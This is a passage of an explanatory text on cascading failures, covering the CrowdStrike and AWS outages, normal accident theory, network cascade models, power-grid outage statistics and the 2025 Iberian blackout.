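On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 percent of the world's total, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through* reports that the crashes grounded flights, took television broadcasts off the air, and disrupted banks, hospitals and retailers. Microsoft attributes the wide effects to the software's use by many businesses that run critical services. The same number of crashes on home computers would probably have grounded very few flights.

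Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can stop the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files of detection rules so that it can recognize new attacks without a new version of the program. In February 2024, the company added a template for rules with 21 fields, but the code that used the template supplied only 20 values. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), this did no harm for months because every rule accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never looked one up. On July 19, a new rule required a specific value there. The program tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, and Windows crashed.

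CrowdStrike's checks missed the mismatch because the program that validated new rules also assumed 21 values, and the 12 automated test cases only used rules that accepted anything in the last field. The four rules that the company had already released through the template also accepted anything in that field. CrowdStrike trusted the next rules partly because these four had worked on customers' computers, but their success could not have revealed a fault in a field that none of them used.

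CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), so computers that were offline during that time did not receive it. It was just after midnight in New York, and many office computers there may have been switched off and so protected by chance. CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon program in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it did not give them the same choice about rule files.

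The computers crashed from a common cause, a new file from CrowdStrike, and did not bring down one another, so protecting one would not have saved the next. Each was tightly coupled to CrowdStrike because a new file took effect before the customer could test or refuse it. The failure also cascaded within the businesses that used the software, as when crashed computers at an airline delayed its flights. A map of the links between the computers would not have shown the danger, which came from their shared supplier.

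The case fits Perrow's theory only partly. CrowdStrike blames a combination of faults: the mismatch, a missing check that would have stopped the program from reading past its list, and a missing test with a specific value in the last field. That combination resembles a system accident, but Perrow says that in the purest system accident nobody did anything seriously wrong, and here any of several routine precautions would have prevented or contained the crashes.

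CrowdStrike has since added the missing checks. It now releases rule files in stages and lets customers decide when to install them. If the July file had gone first to 1 percent of the affected computers, and the company had stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. However, some customers now wait longer for the protection against new attacks that fast releases were meant to provide.

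Falcon also contains AI models for detecting attacks, but CrowdStrike says the rule files are separate from them. The crash came from a pattern-matching program and a miscounted list, and did not involve the AI models, the most sophisticated part of the product.

### The empty address record

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing and storage to other companies. Late on October 19, 2025, one of its databases, DynamoDB, became unreachable in northern Virginia, AWS's largest region. The outage lasted about 15 hours and affected thousands of sites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*.

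Programs find the database through the Domain Name System (DNS), which converts names into numerical addresses much as a phone book converts names into numbers. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new list of addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the lists into use. AWS runs three independent copies so that the updates can continue if one fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) describes what went wrong:

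1. One Enactor confirmed that its list was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer lists, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The second Enactor began to delete lists that were much older than its own.
4. The delayed Enactor, relying on its earlier check, replaced the new list with its old one.
5. The second Enactor deleted that old list, which removed every address for the database.

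This also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand.

Each Enactor followed its instructions, but the instructions were unsafe in combination. The accident required no attack and no failure of the servers holding the data. The three copies of the Enactor were meant to make the system more reliable, but the accident could not have happened in this way with only one. A second check at the moment the list was replaced would probably have prevented it.

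AWS restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, a little over two and a half hours after they disappeared, but most of the outage was still to come. The system that manages AWS's rented servers needs DynamoDB to keep a record, called a lease, for each physical machine. Many leases had expired, and when the database returned, the system tried to renew them all. There were so many that renewals timed out before it could finish, which created more work. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually slowed the incoming requests and restarted parts of the system, and all the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

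That left a backlog of network settings for new servers. Automatic health checks tested some servers before their settings arrived, marked them as faulty, and removed working equipment from service. Engineers turned off part of this automation at 9:36 a.m. to return the equipment to service. Server launches did not return to normal until 1:50 p.m.

These later failures were a cascade, since a healthy server-management system would have prevented the backlog and the bad health checks. The first minutes are harder to classify because the answer depends on which components the analyst includes. Many services lost the database at the same moment, which is a common-cause failure if the analysis covers only those services, but the first step of a cascade if it also covers the database.

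Loose links limited the damage. Servers that were already running kept working because they did not need a new lease, and customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still reach those copies. But some customers of Redshift, another AWS database, could not run queries in any region of the world, because a defect made it contact Virginia to look up user groups. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned but then locked out legitimate users. It was designed to ignore the account system if that system failed to respond, but the account system responded with invalid data.

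AWS had reason to know how heavily other services depended on this database. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a failure in September 2015 that also spread to services relying on the database. After the 2025 outage, AWS turned off the address automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also promised to limit how much equipment the health checks can remove and to slow incoming work when a backlog grows, both of which loosen the coupling.

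### Testing the theory

Like the ground stop, the CrowdStrike and AWS failures are known because of the harm they did, so they are poor tests of the theory. Perrow similarly complains that accident investigators blame conditions they find at the plant that had the accident, while nobody examines the plants that had the same conditions and no accident.

Very few sociological studies had tested normal accident theory when Wolf published *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), which set out a statistical test. Wolf's follow-up, *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), covers 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997. It compares each refinery's available resources with its record of accidental releases of hazardous substances, and finds a statistically significant relationship (*p* = 0.01). If there were no real relationship, one at least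 this strong would appear by chance in about 1 in 100 such studies. Wolf suggests that budget decisions can cause tight coupling, as can the process itself. For example, a manager who cuts spare parts and staff removes slack.

This design is better than a collection of disasters because it compares plants with different records. But money also pays for maintenance and training, so a link between resources and releases does not by itself show that coupling was the cause. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety* reports the same relationship in a sample of the same size and period while controlling for complexity and coupling. If the controls worked, resources affect releases in some way other than through those two properties. Refineries also occupy one small area of Perrow's chart, and many of their releases may be ordinary component failures. The results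 are much stronger evidence that slack improves safety than that some accidents are inevitable.

### The objections

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected in 1999 that the theory applies to only a small share of accidents and that Perrow did not define complexity and coupling well enough for anyone to measure them. Perrow's own judgments support the first point. He says that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not true system accidents, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in all of them. The disagreement over air traffic control supports the second point.

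Dulac and colleagues accept that Perrow identified two real sources of risk but reject his pessimism. They say he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, and they agree that it can backfire. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke loose and blocked the coolant, partly melting the core. But engineers can also replace dangerous materials, remove unnecessary complexity, loosen links, or add interlocks, which prevent one action until another is complete. They can also limit the damage from an accident without predicting every possible cause, as a ship's designer does by providing lifeboats.

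The cap on the redesigned MCAS is a remedy of this kind, since it limits the stabilizer's movement whatever the reason for the command. Perrow also recommends simpler and more loosely coupled designs, so the two sides differ mainly on how often such a redesign is possible at an acceptable cost.

Dulac and colleagues also point out that accidents can happen when no component has failed, because working parts interact unsafely. The AWS Enactors are close to an example of this. Their instructions were flawed, and making each copy follow them more reliably would not have fixed the flaw.

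Other researchers replied to Perrow by studying organizations that seemed to run dangerous systems with very few accidents, including US aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grid operators and firefighting teams. They attributed the good records to an agreed priority on safety, learning from mistakes, extensive redundancy, and a culture that lets staff act locally within shared goals. Such a culture is also an answer to Perrow's problem of central and local control, since staff who have absorbed the same goals may not need orders from the top.

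Dulac and colleagues doubt that these organizations are counterexamples. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes, and air traffic control keeps aircraft well apart, so both have the slack that Perrow says makes systems safer. The researchers who studied these organizations described staff who knew almost everything technical about their work, which implies that the systems did not have complex interactions. Dulac and colleagues also criticize a proposed definition under which an organization is highly reliable if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times and did not. Almost any operating organization could meet that definition, depending on how one counts the opportunities. Carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate.

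The political scientist Scott Sagan compared normal accident theory and high-reliability theory in 1993, using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. According to Perrow, who is not neutral because he developed normal accident theory, Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. Sagan also found that competing interests within the military kept people from learning from accidents, which is a problem of organization more than of coupling.

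Samir Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two sides in 2009. They argued that the theories seem to conflict because they cover different points in time. High-reliability research concentrates on how organizations keep accidents from developing, while Perrow's theory explains what happens once failures begin to interact. But they noted that this leaves both theories hard to disprove. If a complex, tightly coupled system runs safely for decades, a supporter of Perrow can say that its accident has not happened yet, or that the system was less tightly coupled than it looked. If a highly reliable organization has a disaster, supporters of high-reliability theory can say that it had stopped being highly reliable. A fair test would rate the systems before anything went wrong and then compare their accident rates over the same period of operation.

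## How one failure spreads through connected systems

Physicists and engineers have built mathematical models that predict how far a given failure will spread, at least for simplified systems, which Perrow's theory does not do. In some models, failures spread from part to part at a simple average rate. In others, a failure spreads because the failed part's load moves to other parts, or because one network depends on another.

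### Failures that cause more failures

The simplest model ignores what the parts are and counts only how many further failures each failure causes. Call the average λ (the Greek letter lambda). If λ is 0.5, then 100 failures cause 50 more, those 50 cause 25, and so on. Starting from one failure, the expected total is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

as long as λ is less than 1. Mathematicians call this a branching process, because it works like a family tree in which each parent has λ children on average.

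| λ | Expected total failures |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

A small change in λ has little effect on the average size of a cascade when λ is low, but an enormous effect when λ is close to 1. When λ is exactly 1, every cascade in an infinite network eventually dies out, but the average size is infinite because a few cascades are so large. When λ is above 1, a cascade can keep growing until no parts are left to fail.

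Cascades can vary widely around their average size. Suppose each failure has a 10 percent chance of causing nine more and otherwise causes none. Each failure then causes 0.9 more on average (λ = 0.9), and the expected total is ten failures, including the first. But 90 percent of initial failures go no further, so someone who had seen only a few might conclude that failures in this system don't spread.

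*Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) points out that a branching process does not represent any of the physics of a power grid. Its advantage is that engineers can estimate λ from fairly little data and use it to predict the total number of outages. But they can't learn from λ alone why failures spread or how to stop them.

### A failed line's load has to go somewhere

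λ can be high because a system lacks spare capacity. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) describes a model in which each power line that fails adds a fixed load to every surviving line. Suppose a grid has 1,000 lines with spare capacities spread evenly between 0 and 100 units, and each failure adds 0.05 units to every other line. Each failure then overloads an average of 0.5 other lines, so λ is 0.5. If the owner saves money by halving every line's spare capacity, λ rises to 1. The average total number of failures rises from about two to about 40, and it would be infinite if the grid had infinitely many lines.

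Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, developed a model in which the parts carry different loads. Every pair of nodes in a network exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them, and a node's load *L* is the number of these paths that pass through it. Its capacity is

*C* = (1 + α)*L*

where α is the spare capacity as a fraction of the normal load. When a node fails, its traffic takes other routes. Any node whose new load exceeds its capacity fails too, and the traffic moves again.

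The same capacity rule works for four power lines that together carry 100 units to a town. Let α be 1, so that each line can carry twice its normal load, and let the surviving lines share a failed line's load equally. If line A fails, the others follow one at a time:

| Line | Normal load | Capacity | After A fails | After D fails | After C fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 80 | out | out | out |
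| B | 30 | 60 | 43.3 | 55 | 100, overloaded |
| C | 20 | 40 | 33.3 | 45, overloaded | out |
| D | 10 | 20 | 23.3, overloaded | out | out |

The town loses all its power, even though lines B, C and D could together carry 120 units. They fail because the load does not split according to each line's capacity. Losing any line other than A would not have started a cascade, although losing B would have left D exactly at its limit.

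A quick response would have prevented most of the damage. If operators had cut the town's demand by 10 units as soon as A failed, D would have dropped back to its limit of 20 and the other 90 units would have kept flowing. If they had waited until only B was left, they would have had to cut 40 units.

Motter and Lai simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had very many links. When each node could carry 20 percent more than its initial load, removing the node with the highest load affected more than 60 percent of the network. Removing a node at random usually did little, because most nodes carried little. Networks in which every node had three links did not suffer cascades even when spare capacity was only 5 percent. The danger came from concentrating traffic in a few nodes, so the effect of losing a node depended on how much it carried.

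The next part to fail may also be far from the first. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) finds this when it applies Motter and Lai's model to the links of a network instead of its nodes. An operator who watched only the lines next to the failed one would miss the distant overloads.

### Two networks that need each other

A power station needs a communications network to control it, and the communications network needs electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modeled the extreme case, in which every node in one network depends completely on one partner in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest group of nodes in its own network that are still connected to each other.

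The cascade passes back and forth between the power grid and the communications network. When some power stations fail, the computers that depend on them go down. This cuts other computers off from the core of the communications network, so they stop working, and their paired power stations fail too. The cascade ends when the remaining power stations are all connected to one another and so are their paired computers, or when both networks have failed completely.

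For two networks with randomly placed links, the share of nodes still working at the end, *P*, satisfies

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))²

Here *p* is the share of nodes that survived the initial damage, and *k* is the average number of links per node in the undamaged network. The chance that a node has no link to any working node is e^(−*kP*), so the expression in parentheses is the chance that it has at least one. The formula squares that chance because a node and its partner each need such a link. The formula for a single network is the same but without the square.

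Solving both equations with *k* = 4 gives these results:

| Nodes removed at the start | Single network: share still working | Coupled pair: share still working |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and keeps a core until about 75 percent of its nodes are gone, whereas the coupled pair works fairly well until the damage reaches about 39 percent and then collapses completely. Just before the collapse, almost a third of the nodes still work, so an operator judging the danger by how much equipment is still running would get little warning.

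*Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (Dilmoney, Gross and colleagues, 2025) explains the sudden collapse with the branching model. At the critical amount of damage, each failure causes one more on average (λ = 1), so the cascade continues for a while at a roughly steady rate and may die out by chance. But every failure makes the remaining network more fragile, so if the cascade lasts long enough, λ rises above 1 and the rest of the network fails quickly. In an epidemic, by contrast, λ usually falls because each infection leaves fewer people to infect.

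In simulations and formulas, the steady phase lasts longer in bigger networks, but not in proportion to their size. A network with 1,000 times as many nodes takes only about ten times as many steps to collapse. From the critical state, an initial shock only ten times as big gives the larger network the same risk of collapse.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that coupling can reverse the effect of hubs on a network's resilience. A single network with a few heavily linked hubs tolerates random failures well, because a random failure seldom hits a hub. In a coupled pair, a hub may depend on a poorly linked node in the other network. That node is easily cut off, and the hub then fails with it. Among coupled networks with the same average number of links, those with the most uneven distribution of links were the most fragile.

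In this model, nothing has a backup, and a partner's failure takes effect before anyone can respond. The model therefore describes the tightest possible coupling well, but many real links are looser. For example, a telephone exchange with backup batteries can keep working for some hours after losing its power supply.

### When more links reduce the danger

Connected systems can also help each other. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) studied this in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, using a sandpile model in which grains of load fall on random nodes. When a node has too many grains, it topples and passes one to each of its neighbors, which may topple too. Most of these cascades are small, but a few are enormous.

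Researchers simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes each and varied the share of nodes with a link to the other network. Raising this share from 0.1 percent to about 7.5 percent cut the chance of a cascade overloading more than half of the nodes in a given network by about 70 percent, because the neighboring network absorbed some of the load. Beyond 7.5 percent, the chance rose again because more load came back across the links and cascades that began in the neighboring network could spread across more easily.

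This optimum applies to one owner who wants to avoid large cascades. An owner who mainly wanted to avoid small cascades would do best with no links. The largest cascades across both networks also grew as the owners added links, because the links increased the total load that the system could hold. When Brummitt and colleagues instead moved existing links to run between the networks, the largest combined cascades did not grow significantly, so the added load contributed more to these cascades than the connection itself.

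The owners of two connected networks may disagree on how many links to build between them. When one network had three internal links per node and the other had four, the first did best when about 5 percent of its nodes were linked to the other network, and the second did best at about 30 percent.

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, show that dense links between banks make the financial system more stable when shocks are small, but spread the damage when shocks are large enough. Suppose a failing bank owes money equally to ten others, each of which can absorb a loss of $1 million. If it defaults on $5 million, each loses $500,000 and survives, whereas a single creditor would have failed. If it defaults on $20 million, each loses $2 million and all ten fail. A single creditor would also have failed, but the damage might have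 stopped there if that creditor owed nothing to other banks.

A regulator who had seen only small shocks could therefore have years of good evidence that more links made the banks safer, and still be wrong to expect the same in a large shock.

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, challenged the pessimistic result about power and communications more directly. They paired a 2,383-node model of the Polish power grid with a communications network of similar layout. They then disabled 5 percent of the grid's nodes at random and varied how many of the others had a communications link.

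Under a version of Buldyrev's rules, every added link between the power grid and the communications network made the pair more fragile. A second model used a simplified version of how electricity flows. In it, the communications network reported overloaded lines to a control center, which calculated where to cut supply or demand and sent the commands. Every added link then made the grid more robust, even when local power cuts could disable the communications equipment, as long as losing communications did not itself shut down part of the grid.

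In another version, a generator or customer lost power as soon as its communications node failed, and links were harmful again. Korkali and colleagues consider that design unrealistic, because engineers usually try to prevent it and give control equipment backup batteries. The same link can therefore raise or lower the risk depending on what happens when it fails, and an engineer can often choose what happens. In the four-line example, a link that let operators cut 10 units in time would have saved the other 90, but one that shut down line B whenever it lost its signal would have added a new way for a cascade to start.

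### What a map of the wires leaves out

When a power line fails, the current shifts to other paths according to physical laws, and the next overload may be hundreds of miles away rather than on a neighboring line. Many network models leave out this behavior because they are purely topological, meaning they consider only which parts connect to which.

In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) simulated failures and attacks on 40 areas of the eastern US grid and one standard test network. For each simulation, they calculated a topological measure (the average share of generators that a location could no longer reach) and the size of the blackout in a model that approximated the flow of electricity.

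The correlation between the share of connections to generators that were cut off and the size of the blackout was 0.477, where 1 would be a perfect match. For random failures, it was only 0.21. Many disturbances that cut off less than 10 percent of these connections still led to very large blackouts, because they caused overloads that the topological measure didn't include. Which kind of attack appeared most dangerous also depended on the measure used.

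This is a serious problem for using Buldyrev's model as a guide to any particular grid, and for the exact figures from Motter and Lai, whose model sends traffic along the shortest paths. But simulations by Hines and colleagues support one of Motter and Lai's main conclusions, that losing the most heavily loaded nodes does far more damage than losing random ones. Removing the ten nodes that carried the most power blacked out 72 percent of the load on average, compared with 20 percent for ten random nodes and 5 percent for the ten that carried the least. Hines and colleagues also made simplifications, including approximate flow equations and a uniform rule for when overloaded lines disconnect, so their blackout sizes are not measurements either.

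### Tests on outage records

Power companies record every line that disconnects automatically, including the great majority that cause no further failures. Their records are therefore better evidence of how failures spread than a list of famous blackouts.

*Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 10,942 automatic outages from 14 years of one large North American company's records. It treated outages less than an hour apart as part of the same cascade, which gave 6,687 cascades. Of these, 84 percent never spread beyond the first outages. Each outage led directly to an average of 0.28 more, so each initial outage resulted in a total of about 1.4 outages, including itself.

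In cascades that involved bad weather, λ was 0.55, compared with 0.13 in the others. But a storm can knock down several lines within an hour without any of those failures causing another. The method counts these common-cause failures as a cascade, so 0.55 probably overstates how much one outage causes another. Common causes or shared equipment also play a role in the first minute of a cascade. Two lines failed together at the start of 8.4 percent of cascades; if lines failed independently, this would happen at most 0.2 percent of the time.

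*Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (Dobson, 2018) found in the same records that cascades became more likely to continue as they grew, whereas a simple branching process assumes that λ stays the same. Dobson grouped outages that happened within about a minute of each other into generations and calculated how often each generation led to another. His fitted curve implies that the chance of another generation is about 17 percent after the first, 38 percent after the second, 52 percent after the third, and 80 percent after the tenth.

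With a constant λ of 0.28, fewer than one cascade in 80,000 would reach ten generations, compared with about one in 200 on Dobson's curve. Some of the rise in λ could come from mixing calm and stormy periods, since the longest cascades are more often from stormy periods. But Dobson found nearly the same pattern when he excluded storms. The rise resembles the growing fragility in Dilmoney's model, although real grids rarely reach the total collapse that the model predicts.

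Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu (2024) found a similar mixture of many small cases and a few large ones in faster events. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* examines groups of connected lines that went out within the same minute, mostly through the action of protection systems. In 19 years of data from the Pacific Northwest and 12 from New York, 93 percent of the groups contained only one line. Larger groups were rare, but more common than they would have been if the chance of losing one more line stayed the same as a group grew. The method also counts some lines that went out from a shared cause, and an earthquake produced one of the largest groups.

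Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) finds a heavy tail in the local networks that deliver power to homes, where the number of outages in the largest events roughly follows a power law. Under a power law, each doubling in size reduces the probability by the same factor, however large the event already is. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) concludes from the same kind of data that the worst possible blackout has probably not happened yet. The few largest events also dominate any total or average, so a company's average loss over ten quiet years can be a poor estimate of its risk.

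Sandpiles and branching processes with λ near 1 both produce heavy tails, and storms of very different sizes might do so without any cascade, so a heavy tail is not enough to tell which model is right. For example, *Sandpile Economics* (2026) counts 5,253 episodes in 40 countries in which the output of several economic sectors fell sharply in the same year or the next, and finds that their sizes closely match a sandpile model's prediction. But a nationwide recession that hit every sector independently would also count as one large episode.

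Failures can also spread much more readily in simulations than in recorded outages. In *Electrical Power Grid Reliability Assessment Exposed to Straight Line Winds* (2026), wind initially disables an average of 1.32 lines, and overloads then disable 8.58 more. This is equivalent to an average λ of about 0.87, well above the 0.55 that Dobson and colleagues measured in bad weather. The figures are not directly comparable because the networks differ, but the simulation also uses its own overload limits instead of the power companies' actual ratings. *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems Using a Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026) proposes reducing such errors by estimating from past outages how likely a line is to disconnect at each level of overload.

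### The part that fails first

None of these models includes the sophistication of the part that fails first. In the branching model, the outcome depends on how many others that part brings down. In Motter and Lai's model, it depends on the load the part carried, and in Buldyrev's, on how many other parts failed at the same time and what depended on them. A mechanical relay and an advanced computer in the same position would be identical in the equations.

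In the models, losing one ordinary node was enough to disable most of a network under certain traffic conditions when there was too little spare capacity. A large cascade therefore doesn't require sophistication. But the models left sophistication out, so their results can't prove that it is unimportant.

The models also start from an initial failure, so they leave out how a part's design affects how often failures start. If 100 failures start independently each year and λ is 0.9, the yearly total is 1,000. Better equipment that halved the initial failures would cut the total to 500, as would looser links that reduced λ to 0.8. But at the measured λ of 0.28, the total is only 139. Halving the initial failures would reduce it to 69, while stopping all spread would reduce it only to 100. For ordinary outages on that grid, more reliable parts would therefore help more than looser links. The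 links matter most for rare, large cascades, which the average hardly reflects.

Sophistication could also affect which part fails. The worst cascades in Motter and Lai's simulations came from removing the node with the highest load, and finding that node requires knowledge of the network. A capable attacker might have that knowledge and, unlike an accidental fault, could use it to choose a target. The control center in Korkali's simulations is another exception, because it stopped the cascades by calculating the right cuts. In that case the sophistication was in the system that responded to the failure, not in the part that started it.

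In Motter and Lai's model and in Buldyrev's, a part fails only once and is then inactive. Neither model covers a controller that keeps operating after it goes wrong, which can do more damage than one that stops working. The El Dorado router kept flooding the network until L3Harris blocked it, and MCAS pushed the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it.

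## Blackouts spread by simple automatic protection

Power lines disconnect automatically every day. Dobson and colleagues counted about 780 of these outages a year for one large company. Most outages of this kind begin when a protection system follows a fixed rule to prevent damage to one piece of equipment, regardless of how its loss will affect the rest of the grid.

### What a protection system does

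Instruments on a power line measure the voltage, current or frequency, and a relay compares the measurement with a limit. The relay may wait for a set time in case the problem passes. If the measurement is still past the limit, the relay signals a circuit breaker, which opens and cuts off the line. Engineers call this a trip. Similar equipment protects generators, transformers, solar plants and the computers in a data center.

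Tripping too early is usually a less serious mistake for the equipment's owner than tripping too late. A transformer that disconnects needlessly can often return to service the same day, while one that burns out may take months to replace. An owner who thinks only about the transformer will therefore prefer a cautious limit and a short delay.

Disconnecting equipment to protect it can harm everyone if each trip pushes the measured quantity, such as voltage, closer to the limits of other equipment. Suppose 100 solar plants trip when the voltage is too high, with limits spread evenly between 430 and 440 kilovolts (kV). Within that range, every rise of 0.1 kV trips one more plant. If losing a plant raises the voltage by 0.05 kV, each trip causes an average of 0.5 more trips (λ = 0.5), and the trips soon die out. If losing a plant raises the voltage by 0.12 kV, λ is 1.2 and the trips continue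 until no plants are left. Raising every limit by 5 kV would leave λ unchanged, but the voltage would have to climb further before the first trip.

Other protection rules are just as simple but have the opposite effect. When a large generator fails, the frequency of the grid's alternating current drops, which triggers relays to disconnect some customers (load shedding). This reduces the demand on the remaining generators, so each disconnection makes the next one less likely.

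### Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply, which left more than 50 million people without power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls it the most severe blackout on the European grid in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. (ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's transmission grid operators.)

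Grid voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and equipment that stores it briefly in magnetic or electric fields. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and producing it raises the voltage. A power line absorbs reactive power when it carries a heavy current but can produce it when the current is light. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains that operators have to correct voltage locally because sending much reactive power over a long distance would require unacceptably large voltage differences.

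Wind and solar plants were supplying about 70 percent of Spain's generation that day, much of it in the southwest, where few conventional plants were available to control the voltage. In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage on the grid twice began to swing back and forth. Investigators traced the first swings to the controls of converters, the electronics that connect wind and solar plants to the grid. In the second, generators in Spain and Portugal swung against those in eastern Europe, a familiar pattern.

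Operators damped the swings by following an agreed procedure. Among other steps, they reconnected power lines and reduced exports to France. Both steps left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. It was still within the permitted range at 12:32, when the final sequence began. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarizes the panel's 472-page report, including these events (amounts are in megawatts, MW):

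| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, small ones lost another 208 MW, and net demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped, cutting off 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lost 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions tripped, removing 928 MW |
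| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to Morocco and France tripped |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnected, and the system collapsed |

Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. A plant that absorbed 20 units at full output would absorb 10 at half output and none after it tripped. Each trip removed equipment that had been holding the voltage down and reduced the flow on the lines. Both effects raised the voltage, which tripped more plants. The trips up to 12:33:18, the lost output of small plants and the rise in net demand add up to about 2,500 MW, or a tenth of Spain's load. The rest of the load lost power within the next six seconds.

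The first large trip happened at a voltage that the main grid was supposed to tolerate. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, the 400 kV grid near Granada was at 417.9 kV, below even the usual European limit of 420 kV. The protection responded to the voltage on the transformer's other side, which connects to a 220 kV network. When the first Badajoz substation lost its plants, the voltage on the 400 kV grid measured 435.4 kV, although the trip may have affected that reading.

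Spanish rules left almost no room between normal operation and disconnection. They allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, but plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some plants were set to disconnect below the required voltage, and some tripped instantly when a short delay might have kept them connected through a brief voltage rise. The trade site Digital Substation reports that at least ten of the trips broke the rules.

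But protection settings were only one of many causes, and the panel found that no single cause would have produced the collapse alone. Several conventional plants required to help control the voltage often failed to supply or absorb the required reactive power. Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, but only about 58 percent of their capacity was in use at 12:32. This was partly because operators had disconnected some of them when the voltage dipped during the earlier swings. Operators had to reconnect them by hand and did not have time.

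The panel found in simulations that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia (the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in speed) would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. This counts against the popular explanation that the grid failed because solar and wind plants provide too little inertia.

The wind and solar plants could also have helped to hold the voltage down. Their converters can adjust reactive power in response to voltage, and Portugal already used them this way. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), asked in 2020 for a rule allowing this, but the regulator approved it only in June 2025, two months after the blackout. The plants mostly needed a different control mode rather than more capable equipment, so the danger came from both how the devices behaved and the grid they fed.

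Automatic load shedding, which usually stops a cascade, worked as designed in both countries but was of little use because its designers had planned for low frequency rather than high voltage. By disconnecting customers, it also left power lines more lightly loaded, which may have pushed the voltage higher still.

Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal 5,900 MW. The first line from France was live again at 12:44, according to ENTSO-E (2025). Operators also tried to restart several Spanish regions using local power stations, but some attempts failed, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbors. Portugal's grid was fully back at 12:22 a.m. the next day and Spain's transmission grid at about 4:00 a.m.

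### Northern Virginia, July 10, 2024

In Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's densest concentrations of data centers, the equipment that disconnected belonged to customers. The event began with a short circuit on a 230 kV power line after the failure of a lightning arrester, a device that diverts surges to the ground.

Many short circuits on overhead lines last only a moment, so automatic controls usually reconnect a line after it trips, in case the fault has gone. Here the fault was permanent. The controls at each end of the line tried to reconnect it three times. The first attempts from the two ends coincided, so the line had six short circuits in 82 seconds, including the original one. Its protection system cleared every one correctly, in 66 milliseconds or less, but during each short circuit the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

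Data centers use batteries to ride through voltage dips, and many return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. Some also count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch to backup power until someone reconnects them to the grid by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this approach "3 strikes you're out".

The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid almost at once and did not return for hours. In total, the data centers disconnected about 1,500 MW of demand, none of it through utility equipment. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, published these figures in its *Incident Review* in January 2025.

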